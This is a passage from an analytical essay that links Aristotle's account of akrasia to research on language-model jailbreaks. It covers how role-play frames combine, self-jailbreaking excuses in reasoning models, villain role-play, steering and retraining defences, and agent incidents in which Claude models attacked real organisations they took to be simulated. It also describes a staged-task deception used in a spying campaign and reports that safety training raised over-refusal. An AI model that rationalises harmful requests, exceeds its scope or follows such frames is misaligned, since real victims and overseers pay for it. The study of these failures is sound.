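The frame may not have caused all of this fall. In Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain prompts began with a system message, a standing instruction before the conversation, telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. The framed prompts left it out. Removing this description of the agent could weaken the rule's agent term before any role-play begins. Gemma's format has no place for a system message, so its plain and framed prompts differed only in the frame, and its refusals on AdvBench still fell from 52.7 to 4.2 per cent. The frame can evidently cause most of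 the fall in one model, but the comparison does not show how much of the fall it caused in the others.

### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

Chowdhury and colleagues measured hidden states in two places. One was the request itself, averaged over its tokens. The other was the set of formatting markers just before the answer. In each place, they subtracted the average state for benign requests from the average state for their harmful counterparts. If r is this difference for plain requests and δ is the difference for the same requests inside a frame, the score is:

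ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means harmful and benign requests are as far apart along the original direction inside the frame as outside it, and a score of 0 means no difference remains along that direction. The study calls the score *harmfulness retention* (HR) when measured at the request and *refusal transfer* (RT) when measured at the start of the answer.

Suppose again that hidden states had only two numbers. If r is (3, 4) at the request and the frame changes the difference to (3, 3), HR is (3 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25, or 0.84. If r is (4, −3) at the start of the answer and the frame changes the difference to (1, 0.5), RT is (1 × 4 − 0.5 × 3) / 25, or 0.1. RT is this low because the difference has both shrunk to less than a quarter of its original length and turned away from r.

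The researchers then divided the harmful requests that each model had refused without a frame into those it stopped refusing inside the frame and those it still refused. The AdvBench scores below are averages over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | HR, refusal lost | HR, refusal kept | RT, refusal lost | RT, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
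| Gemma 2 9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.756 | none kept | 0.067 | none kept |

In the three models that kept some refusals, retention, measured at the request, was 0.75 to 0.80 where the frame stopped the model from refusing and about the same where it did not. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, it was slightly higher where the frame succeeded. Transfer, measured at the start of the answer, was 0.09 to 0.14 where the frame succeeded and 0.26 to 0.30 where it failed. Transfer therefore distinguished successful frames from unsuccessful ones, while retention did not. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern *safety-relay attenuation*.

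HarmBench gave the same pattern with somewhat higher transfer scores. So did Llama 3.1 70B, although the one frame tested on it, the security exercise, raised harmful answers only from 2.5 to 34.2 per cent. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3 with written reasoning switched on, but that measurement comes before the reasoning starts.

Some groups were very small. In the academic frame, Llama kept refusing only four AdvBench requests and stopped refusing 453. The gap in transfer remained when the researchers left out frames with fewer than 20 requests still refused, and when they measured both groups against the same reference direction.

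Transfer fell more consistently because the difference between the models' representations of harmful and benign requests shrank than because it changed direction. On AdvBench, this difference kept 88 to 99 per cent of its length at the request but only 17 to 29 per cent at the start of the answer, where the models represented the two kinds of request much more similarly.

The contrast between the two places is partly due to the order of the prompt. Hidden states at the request depend only on the text up to that point, so closing instructions placed after it cannot change them. Retention there would stay the same even if those instructions led the model to reinterpret the request. The persona and the start of the scenario come before the request and could have lowered retention, but apparently did so only slightly.

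High retention therefore shows only that the model registered a difference when it read the request. The model may no longer have been using this information when it began to answer, so a loss of knowledge like that of Moss's akratic woman remains possible.

### How the parts of a frame combine

A second experiment tested every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions, with the same policy on system messages throughout. These are the average results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over 257 AdvBench requests, 200 HarmBench requests and the four frames. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful help.

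| Parts of the frame present | Harmful answers (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Closing instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

Each part had little effect alone but a much larger one when combined with the others. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

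The persona added less than four points by itself, which suggests that a frame does not work only by changing the rule's agent term. The scenario was not enough by itself either, which suggests that it does not change what the request is taken to be on its own. The closing instructions look more like a rival rule, since they tell the model what to produce and how. They had a large effect when combined with a scenario, which suggests that a new description and an order to act on it work together. An explicit rival rule is not essential, however, because persona and scenario without closing instructions still produced harmful answers about half the time.

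The table also shows that a model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. Persona with scenario had almost the same refusal rate as scenario with closing instructions, but its rate of harmful answers was 15 points lower. The groups used for the retention and transfer scores were defined only by whether the model refused, so "refusal lost" includes some harmless or useless answers.

These figures depend on judgements by other language models, which marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what would happen if every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions, or the reverse, would still increase harmful answers, but the effect of adding the persona to both could vanish or reverse. No one has checked a representative sample of the labels by hand.

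### Reversing the internal change

To test whether the states at the start of the answer affect refusal, the researchers calculated the part of the difference between harmful and benign requests that the frame had removed there (r − δ), then added it back without changing the prompt. At the most effective settings, Llama again refused every request it had stopped refusing, in all four frames. On AdvBench, the corresponding rates were 92 to 100 per cent in Gemma and 71 to 100 per cent in Qwen2.5. Qwen3 was less consistent, with refusals rising by 99.2 points in the security exercise but by only 0.2 in the military briefing.

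These results are best cases, because the researchers tested each edit on the requests they had used to calculate it. They show that the internal change can make the model stop refusing, but they are weaker evidence about whether the model lacked a premise or a conclusion. An edit just before the answer could supply either one, or it could simply make words of refusal more likely, as adding the refusal direction did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

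In a separate set of edits, the researchers averaged the hidden states for harmful requests separately with and without one part of the frame, then shifted the model towards the average without it. Removing the scenario's effect this way, with the closing instructions present and no persona, cut harmful answers by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but it also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 and 87.4 points, respectively. The researchers calculated the edit from harmful requests alone, so it may have carried a general tendency to refuse along with anything specific to harm.

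It is hard to judge how much practical harm the edit does, because the frames had already spoiled many answers to benign requests. In the military briefing, 82 per cent of the unedited Gemma's answers to these requests were incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant, and 9 per cent were useful. After the edit, Gemma refused nearly all of the requests, yet more than 40 per cent of its answers contained something useful, such as a safe alternative.

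A narrower edit in Llama was more selective. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads, which carry information between tokens, with the outputs recorded for the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers in the security exercise fell by 56.2 points across 258 requests, while refusals of benign requests changed by less than half a point. Most of the 258 requests had been used in earlier analyses, so this was not a fully independent test. The study also did not establish that the edit works by restoring refusal transfer, because the three heads could influence refusal by another route.

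### What the message is and what the model does by writing it

At first sight, the retention scores are evidence against a missing particular premise. Suppose the four frames behave like the fraud story. The model's hidden states then still distinguish a request for a message to trick a pensioner from a request for a genuine bank letter, and they do so equally well whether the model writes the fraudulent message or refuses. This matches the prediction for a missing conclusion.

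But a swindler's message differs from a bank letter mainly in what it says, so retention may reflect only a judgement about the content ("this message would work as a fraud"). The rule requires a judgement about the act ("by writing this I help a fraud").

With a plain request, the two judgements go together, because the user has given no other reason for wanting the message. The story separates them, because the model must judge whether the message would fool someone in order to write a convincing swindler for a novelist, but may classify its own act as writing a character's lines. The rule forbids helping with fraud but not recognising it, so the model would not apply the rule. It would then be like Anscombe's man, who does not know that the plank he is sawing is Smith's.

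The formula makes this possibility harder to dismiss. Suppose a frame adds the same vector f to the hidden states of every request inside it, harmful or benign. The framed difference is then (μ_harmful + f) − (μ_benign + f), which equals r, so retention is exactly 1 however large f is. If f represented "this is material for a briefing", the model could have reclassified every request without changing the score. Chowdhury and colleagues do not discuss this case, but they say the scores describe a contrast between harmful and benign requests, not a separate reading for each.

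One of their side results may reflect such a general shift. When Llama received benign requests inside the security exercise, with the scenario and closing instructions but no persona, the judge model rated 31.4 per cent of its answers as harmful. Perhaps the frame led Llama to treat innocent requests as requests for an attack. The judge may also have mistaken defensive advice for harmful advice, and it is impossible to tell from the study which happened.

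Other studies also suggest that harm recognition follows content. Zhao and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests and found that the models' harmfulness scores for new requests hardly changed, even though they now accepted many of them. The scores therefore seem to reflect how a model reads a text more than what it takes itself to be doing, although they would also have stayed the same if the training had removed only the step from premises to refusal. In *HARC*, the harmfulness direction that appears while Llama writes its answer stays aligned with the one at the request. The model may therefore be registering the same property of the text in both places, which would make the late return of the signal weaker evidence that the model recognises its own act.

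Chowdhury and colleagues came closest to varying the act when they changed one instruction in the scenario, and this new description of the task was enough to remove many refusals. Some versions asked for a way to carry out an activity, and others asked for an analysis of the same activity. Of the sampled requests, Llama refused every one that asked for a method, but gave harmful answers to between 53.1 and 81.2 per cent of those that asked for an analysis.

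The researchers then copied the outputs of the three attention heads from the "carry out" prompts into the "analyse" prompts, which cut harmful answers by 43.8 to 59.4 points. Copying the outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the rate of harmful answers, by −12.5 points in one direction and +25.0 in the other. The outputs therefore seem to reflect not only the kind of act requested but partly the wording of the request. The test used only 32 requests.

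Role-play could also alter the act by changing the agent. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model's hidden states lie from those of its usual assistant persona, a kind of signal that the studies of harmfulness and refusal lacked. In one conversation, a user told Qwen 3 32B to act as an information broker engaged in insider trading, and the model's states began far from the assistant's. When the researchers limited how far those states could move, Qwen still took the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. It could apparently play a broker while remaining an assistant. If this holds beyond a single example, some role-play removes "I am an AI assistant" from the particular premise without changing the judgement about the content.

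The distinction between content and act could prevent any measurement of harm recognition from counting against the missing-premise hypothesis, because a defender could always say that a high reading of harm concerns only the content. Small models may also have no separate judgement about the act. They might go directly from the content and form of a request to a tendency to refuse or comply, and a missing act judgement would then be a description of their behaviour, not a cause of it.

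### A measurement that could separate them

To find out, researchers would need to vary the content and the act independently. To vary the content, they could compare requests for a working scam message with requests for a genuine bank letter, keeping the stated use the same. To vary the act, they could keep the scam message the same and change only its stated use, as in the comparison suggested earlier between a training course and a real fraud. Averaging over many frauds and many innocent uses would give one direction for harmful content and another for harmful acts. Researchers should take every measurement after the model has read the whole prompt, because text that comes later can't affect a signal measured earlier.

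The test case would be a user who says he wants to deceive a pensioner and then asks for the message as part of a story. His stated aim makes the true description of the act clear, whereas an unexplained request for a story could come from a real novelist. If the content signal stays high and the act signal falls, the story has removed the particular premise in the sense that matters for the rule. Strengthening the act signal should then restore refusal, and changing the weight of the story instruction should have less effect. If both signals stay high and the model complies, it has the premise but either fails to reach the conclusion or follows a rival rule. If researchers find no signal that changes with the act while the content stays fixed, they would have little reason to attribute a separate act judgement to the model.

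The act signal must also differ from the refusal signal, or the experiment would only show again that the model had stopped refusing. Researchers could check this with Zhao and colleagues' reversed question, asking inside the story whether the message would deceive a real person and whether writing it would help this user deceive one. If the answers were yes to the first question and no to the second, they would separate content from act. Strengthening the act signal should then change the second answer without changing the first.

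But a direction calculated from plain requests may not keep its meaning inside a frame. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated ethical from unethical answers to ordinary questions. After a user told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth, and a few exchanges followed that pattern, the unethical answers scored as more ethical than the ethical ones. The team had more success with facts when it included such conversations in the data used to find the direction. Even then, the direction inverted for questions about the topic of a role-play, including whether the model was conscious.

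A low act signal inside a role-play could therefore mean that the model has lost the judgement or now represents it differently. Researchers could calculate the direction from framed and plain requests together, then test it on kinds of frame they left out. The fraud story may be easier to start with than a long role-play, because Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker changes when the text before the questions was openly a science-fiction story.

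## Reasoning models that supply their own excuse

In the jailbreaks described so far, the user supplies the story, role or purpose that redescribes the request. Some reasoning models supply one themselves. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can read the redescription as it develops.

### Benign assumptions that no user suggested

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models further trained on mathematics, code or science problems. They gave the models 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any framing. The models gave harmful answers less than 5 per cent of the time before the extra training and 60 to 95 per cent of the time after it. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, then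 answered. Other models assumed that a question was hypothetical, or that the user wanted the information for education or fiction.

Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*. They count a case when the answer is harmful and at least one sentence of the reasoning contains such an excuse. These cases made up 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so self-jailbreaking explains only part of the loss of safety. An answer needed only one useful detail to count as harmful.

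In more than 85 per cent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning also identified the request as harmful or illegal. That share partly reflects the definition, because GPT-5 picked out the excuses and was instructed to look for a model that understood the harm and rationalised it anyway. In a separate test that avoids this problem, the researchers asked the models whether each request was safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 per cent of the time. Every request was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored even higher. But the models could at least correctly label requests that they went on to answer.

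The excuses did not obviously come from the training data. One of the models, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach did not come across typical phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in them. Perhaps the examples taught the model a general habit of trying another reading of a problem when the first one doesn't produce an answer. That habit helps with puzzles, but when a request is harmful, the first reading is correct and the model should not look for another. The problem is not limited to these models. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of harmful reasoning labelled sentence by sentence, notes that many open reasoning models comply with harmful requests without any jailbreak.

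### One chain of thought, sentence by sentence

Yong and Bach tracked two internal signals through a chain of thought from the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. They derived the first, perceived harmfulness, by telling a model to classify requests as safe or as unsafe and comparing its hidden states. They derived the second, compliance, in the same way by telling it to accept or refuse requests. Perceived harmfulness corresponds roughly to harm recognition, and compliance to the opposite of the refusal signal.

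The user asked for help creating a website that promotes white supremacy and glorifies hate crimes. The model treats this as a technical job in its first five sentences and divides it into parts. It notes in the sixth that promoting hate is illegal in many places, and in the seventh it proposes a mock website "for educational purposes or something". It objects in the eighth that the user asked how to create the site, which might mean a real one, but in the tenth it guesses that the user is curious or needs it for a story.

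The model then writes that it must be careful, repeats the request in full, and states that "as a responsible AI assistant" it has to keep the information from being used for harm. In the next sentence, it suggests that the user may be a student researching extremism. By the twenty-first sentence, it is planning to give general instructions with a warning. In the twenty-third, it concludes that such a site should be created only for education, satire or parody. In its answer, the model calls the website illegal and unethical, then explains how to set it up.

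Perceived harmfulness fell and compliance rose at the sentences that made excuses. Yong and Bach used two methods to find the harmfulness direction, and both showed clear drops at the seventh and twenty-third sentences. The level of the signal is harder to interpret than its changes, because before the reasoning began, one method registered harmful requests as safe and the other registered them as unsafe.

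This chain of thought includes the rule and correctly identifies the agent, but it changes the purpose of the website, which belongs to the object term of the particular premise. It also contains something like the moral struggle that Ross found missing from Aristotle's account, since the correct description of the request returns several times before the model settles on the excuse.

To test whether the excuses caused the changes, Yong and Bach took 102 cases they had labelled by hand. They paused the model at an excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone, keeping the earlier reasoning the same. The original sentences lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9 on average and raised compliance by 3.1. The replacements changed each by 0.2 or less.

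This result also bears on whether models have any signal for the act as well as the content. Perceived harmfulness fell even though the request stayed the same and only its supposed purpose changed. But the researchers measured it at the end of the new sentence, so the signal may partly reflect that sentence's innocent subject.

### Restoring recognition and training against the excuse

Yong and Bach strengthened the perceived harmfulness signal immediately after an excuse to test whether restoring the model's recognition of harm would also restore refusal. Without this change, about 90 per cent of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. The model refused more often the more they strengthened the signal. In the website example, its reasoning now included the possibility that the user was planning something illegal, and it declined to help.

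Following Zhao and colleagues, Yong and Bach also had the model classify harmful requests instead of answering them. Weakening perceived harmfulness led it to call the requests safe, whereas weakening compliance led it to say it could not assist. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. These results make it more likely that the steering restored the model's judgement of harm and that the refusals followed from that judgement, as we would expect if the particular premise had been missing.

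To repair s1.1, Yong and Bach retrained it from its original starting point, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 science and puzzle examples. In the added examples, a model identifies the policy that a harmful request would break, explains why, and refuses. The share of harmful answers to StrongREJECT fell from 80.2 to 4.9 per cent, and performance in science and mathematics did not decline.

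The retrained model still made excuses in the reasoning before about 37 per cent of its safe answers. It refused anyway because the compliance signal had fallen. In Aristotle's terms, it is more like the self-controlled person, who has the appetite but does not act on it, than like someone who is never tempted. When asked how to create a computer virus, for example, it considered discussing viruses historically, noted that the user wanted instructions, and refused.

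The retraining also helped against jailbreaks, though less completely. On a varied set of them, the share of harmful answers fell from 90.7 to 19.7 per cent. In a similar Llama model, using all 1,000 available safety examples instead of 50 reduced that share only from 24.6 to 21.4 per cent.

Such training may also make models refuse too much. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested the full set of 1,000 examples on Qwen3-8B in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026). Harmful compliance fell from 86.9 to 41.0 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0 to 45.5 per cent. They did not test the 50-example version, which might cause less over-refusal.

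### Recognition followed by a warning

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, described the same failure in the same month. They divided each chain of thought into three stages, in which the model identifies a risk, analyses it and decides how to respond. They examined harmful answers to 2,000 prompts. In nearly 80 per cent of these answers, the model had identified the harm in the first stage and overridden that judgement later. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7 per cent. The prompts came from a collection of jailbreaks, so in this study the user may have suggested some of the excuses.

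Benign reinterpretations of the request made up 37 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In another 57 to 59 per cent, the model assumed that adding a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable. The rest involved confused logic.

The warnings fit the missing-premise account less well, because a model that warns the reader about a dangerous answer has correctly described the content as dangerous. It may have redescribed its own act as cautioning the reader, or it may have compromised between the rule against harm and the rule to be helpful.

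Mao and colleagues also tried to correct the reasoning at the point where it went wrong. In one method, the model kept its first recognition of harm and rewrote the later stages, and they then trained it on the corrected chains of thought. In Qwen3-32B, the average rate of harmful answers across five safety tests fell from 39.8 to 6.1 per cent, while average performance on mathematics, science and coding fell by less than one point.

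A second method kept the faulty reasoning and added a self-check after it. This worked best when the model trained only on the self-check and the answer. When Qwen3-8B also trained on the faulty reasoning, its rate of harmful answers to one set of jailbreaks rose from 26.8 to 59.8 per cent, evidently because it learned the excuse even though the self-check corrected it.

### Moral disengagement in role-play

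The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without losing the sense that they are good. He called the process *moral disengagement*. People normally hold themselves to moral standards, but they can suspend those standards by thinking about what they are doing in a way that makes it seem acceptable. He identified eight ways of doing this:

- presenting the harm as serving a higher moral purpose (moral justification)
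- giving the act a milder name
- comparing it with something worse
- attributing responsibility to an authority
- spreading responsibility across a group
- ignoring or minimising the consequences
- denying the victim human qualities
- blaming the victim

Several of these change the particular premise. A swindler who calls his fraud "sales" has renamed the act, and one who says his boss is responsible has changed who is acting. Moral justification can instead leave the description of the act alone and appeal to a more important principle.

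Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, used Bandura's list to study role-play jailbreaks. They chose 80 characters, 20 at each of four moral levels, from heroes to villains. They matched each character with five harmful tasks and rewrote each task as a scene that suited the character, giving 400 cases. Eight models played the characters, and four of them showed their reasoning. These are the percentages of harmful answers for five of the models:

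| Model | No character | Heroes | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7 | 18.5 | 35.4 | 76.1 | 57.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 |

Most models were safer when playing heroes than when playing no character, and much less safe when playing egoists. Differences between the characters' tasks do not explain this pattern, because Qwen3-32B still gave far fewer harmful answers as heroes than as villains when the heroes were given the villains' tasks.

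Much of the effect came from the character alone. Before the tasks were rewritten as scenes, adding a villain raised the rate of harmful answers to 89.9 per cent in Qwen3-32B and 74.7 per cent in DeepSeek. Chowdhury and colleagues had found that a persona alone added less than four points, but their personas were professionals with an assignment, and Qin and colleagues started from tasks that already contained persuasion.

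In the reasoning written for villains, the four models recognised the risk in 69.2 per cent of cases on average. They argued in 73.2 per cent that they had to comply to stay in character, but in only 4.5 per cent that the harm was irrelevant because the scene was fictional. Three of the models made the argument about staying in character in about 90 per cent of cases or more, but GPT-OSS-20B, which usually refused, made it in 17.2 per cent.

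Qin and colleagues class staying in character as moral justification, which stretches Bandura's term because fidelity to a role is not a higher moral purpose. It looks more like a rival rule, since the model does not deny that the request is harmful but says that something else matters more. The low figure for fiction fits poorly with the hypothesis, which would predict that models reason that this is only a story. But the prompts asked the models to play a role, which may have encouraged arguments about the role, and a study of plain fiction might find a different balance.

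The study also claims that 92 per cent of successful jailbreaks with villains contained a moral justification after the model had identified the harm. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Qwen3-32B complied in 86 per cent of villain cases and recognised the risk in 66 per cent, so it can have recognised the risk first in at most about three-quarters of the cases where it complied.

To reduce harmful compliance, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 180 corrected examples, mixed with harmless role-play. In each corrected example, the character feels an impulse to comply for the sake of consistency, checks whether the request could do real-world harm, and rejects consistency as a reason to comply. The character then refuses in character, as a thief might out of professional pride. On new cases, the share of harmful answers fell from 25.8 to 8.6 per cent. With characters the model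 had not seen in training, it fell from 7.8 to 4.4 per cent.

This success is weak evidence for the diagnosis. A model trained on general safety reasoning, with no mention of moral disengagement, gave harmful answers 3.3 per cent of the time with the new characters and stayed in role slightly better than the specially trained model. The special training helped more clearly on another role-play test, where both models rarely gave harmful answers but the general one usually dropped the character. The special training examples also combined a check on the real situation with an argument against the rival rule, so the results cannot show which of the two helped.

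### Rewriting the particular premise from within

In Aristotle's account, appetite drives out a person's knowledge that this cake is forbidden, or leaves it unused, and the person acts on "this is sweet" instead. In self-jailbreaking, the model starts with the correct description, "this is a request for hate propaganda", and replaces it with "this may be a student's project", though nobody has deceived it. The person who gave the fatal medicine never had the correct description, so self-jailbreaking is closer to akrasia than to acting from ignorance.

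The replacement is of a different kind, however, because the cake really is sweet, while the student is a guess that nothing in the request supports. Moss's frightened coward, who mistakes a stranger for an enemy, is a better parallel.

The parallel also needs a counterpart to appetite. Yong and Bach's compliance signal is a candidate, because at the end of the request, before any reasoning, it was already much higher in s1.1 than in the original model, so the inclination preceded the excuse. But appetite is a passing desire for a particular thing, whereas training permanently changed the model's parameters and inclined it to comply with many kinds of requests. Nothing in the results suggests that the model is attracted to the harmful things users request. Strengthening the rule "be helpful" could have the same effect, in which case the excuse might be how a conflict between two rules appears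 in writing.

Aristotle's akratic person regains his knowledge when the appetite fades. The model does not recover with time. Whether it judges a request correctly depends on its task, and it gives the right answer whenever someone asks only whether the request is safe.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how a rule and a contrary inclination interact. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on a written constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The versions trained on the constitution were slower to learn this, but by the end they gave harmful answers nearly as often as the original model.

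In the versions trained on the constitution, 92 per cent of harmful answers followed an argument in the model's reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent in the original model. One argument was that a shiv is "just a small weapon", and another was that a question about using stolen card details was acceptable because the crime was not violent. These arguments resemble those of the defendant in Aristotle's *Rhetoric* who admits the act but disputes what it should be called. The results suggest that a model that has firmly learned a rule is more likely to produce an excuse when training rewards it for breaking that rule.

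Reminding the models of their constitution did not restore their refusals. We would expect this if they still had the universal premise, since the reminder repeated the rule without correcting their view of the request. The experiment used one fairly small model and deliberately rewarded the bad behaviour, so it shows that this can happen but not how often ordinary training causes it.

### Whether the written reasoning causes the answer

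This evidence would mean less if the model's answer were already set before it began to write. Ri and colleagues found signs of this in four open models. A simple classifier, given the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning, could predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first token itself was a much weaker predictor.

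They also cut the reasoning short at different points and generated several answers from each point. In most cases, the answers already agreed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Between 15 and 34 per cent of the chains of thought switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. For 71 to 92 per cent of these switches, they detected no significant effect on the final answer.

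An excuse in a chain of thought may therefore be a justification for something the model was going to do anyway, as it can be in people. Aristotle's warning about the drunk man's verses applies to a model's chain of thought as well as to its answers when questioned.

These results are compatible with those of Yong and Bach. An outcome can be predictable before the reasoning and still depend on it, just as a friend's excuse for a third slice of cake may be predictable and still help him to eat it. In the chain of thought about the website, the first excuse came in the seventh of 26 sentences, so an early excuse could settle the answer and leave later ones with little effect. Some changes of direction in the study by Ri and colleagues did affect the answer, and 87 to 98 per cent of those moved it the way the text suggested. Yong and Bach also cite an earlier finding that preventing such models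 from reasoning makes them substantially safer.

As another defence, Qin and colleagues report that a judge shown only the reasoning predicted, with 93.5 per cent agreement, whether the model would comply. But a justification written after the model had settled on its answer would predict the answer just as well. The reasoning can also mislead. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a model that planned to avoid harmful content, then produced it in the answer under the label of academic research. A safety classifier rated the reasoning safe and the answer harmful.

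The most direct test would combine the two methods by replacing an excuse with a neutral sentence, as Yong and Bach did, and counting how often the final answer changed. If the answer rarely changed, the excuse would be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

### Evidence from leading models

Nearly all of this work used open models that are smaller or older than the leading ones. Gemini 3 Flash, in the table above, behaved much like the open models when it played villains, but the study did not analyse its reasoning. In the answers Franco read, Fable 5.1 refused and then supplied what the user had asked for. These answers resemble the warnings that Mao and colleagues found, but they are final answers, so they do not show whether Fable 5.1 reasoned its way to an excuse.

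The closest evidence comes from two incidents involving AI agents in 2026. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards for breaking rules could be one factor in both. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. The OpenAI agents seem to have classified the act correctly and gone ahead, while the Claude model had an excuse that would have made its attack harmless if true.

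## Agents that misjudge whether a situation is real

A user who asks for a scam message inside a story is telling the truth about the story, but an AI agent often has to act on descriptions that may be false. If someone tells the agent that an attack is only an exercise, the target could be a practice machine or a company's live server. The agent would take the same actions in either case, but only the attack on the live server would harm anyone.

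### A false purpose and a divided task

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

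The operators first had to get past Claude's training against harmful behaviour, so they said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping to test defences. Anthropic calls this role-play, but the important claim was about the purpose of the work. Companies hire people to attack their own systems, so the work would have been acceptable if the claim had been true.

The group's software also split each attack into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instances that carried them out could not see the wider plan. However, Anthropic also describes Claude as dividing up the work, so some instances may have seen more of the plan than others. Claude also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which would be unusual in a test of someone's defences.

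The report includes none of Claude's reasoning, so it does not show whether any instance doubted the operators. On the published evidence, this is mainly a case of deception, like that of the person who gave the fatal medicine. But the record would look much the same if a model had noticed the mismatch and carried on anyway.

### What three Claude models took their targets to be

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that were misled by accident. Claude was doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the exercises. Three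 models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In all four of its runs, it recognised that the company was real but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package in a public repository. It wrote early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package.

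An internal research model also concluded that it was in a simulation. It broke into a real company's system, but stopped when it recognised that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness. It left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real. In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

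The September analysis added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed. It then broke into another organisation's machine. In its reasoning, the model never called the environment a simulation, but it usually treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

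### The same evidence in and out of context

To test how Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence, Anthropic showed separate instances of the same model the result of each action Mythos 5 had taken, without the earlier context. These instances judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent of the results as real and had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation.

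Mythos 5 could therefore supply the correct particular premise when it saw the evidence without the earlier context. Part of the difference is reasonable, however, because that context included an assurance in the prompt that there was no internet access. The separate instances were also asked directly whether each result was real, while the original instance had to raise that question itself.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published, it almost never did. Moss's akratic woman also loses her knowledge before she acts, but Mythos 5 chose its plan while it could still acknowledge the danger.

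Anthropic then replayed the incident from just before that commitment and changed the evidence. With stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 said the internet might be real in 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without those signs. When the evidence included an explicit statement that the repository was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package there, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

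This resembles the earlier test for telling a deceived model from a tempted one. In that test, a deceived model should stop once it has reliable information. Mythos 5 stopped when it was certain but not when it had strong evidence, so deception is only part of the explanation.

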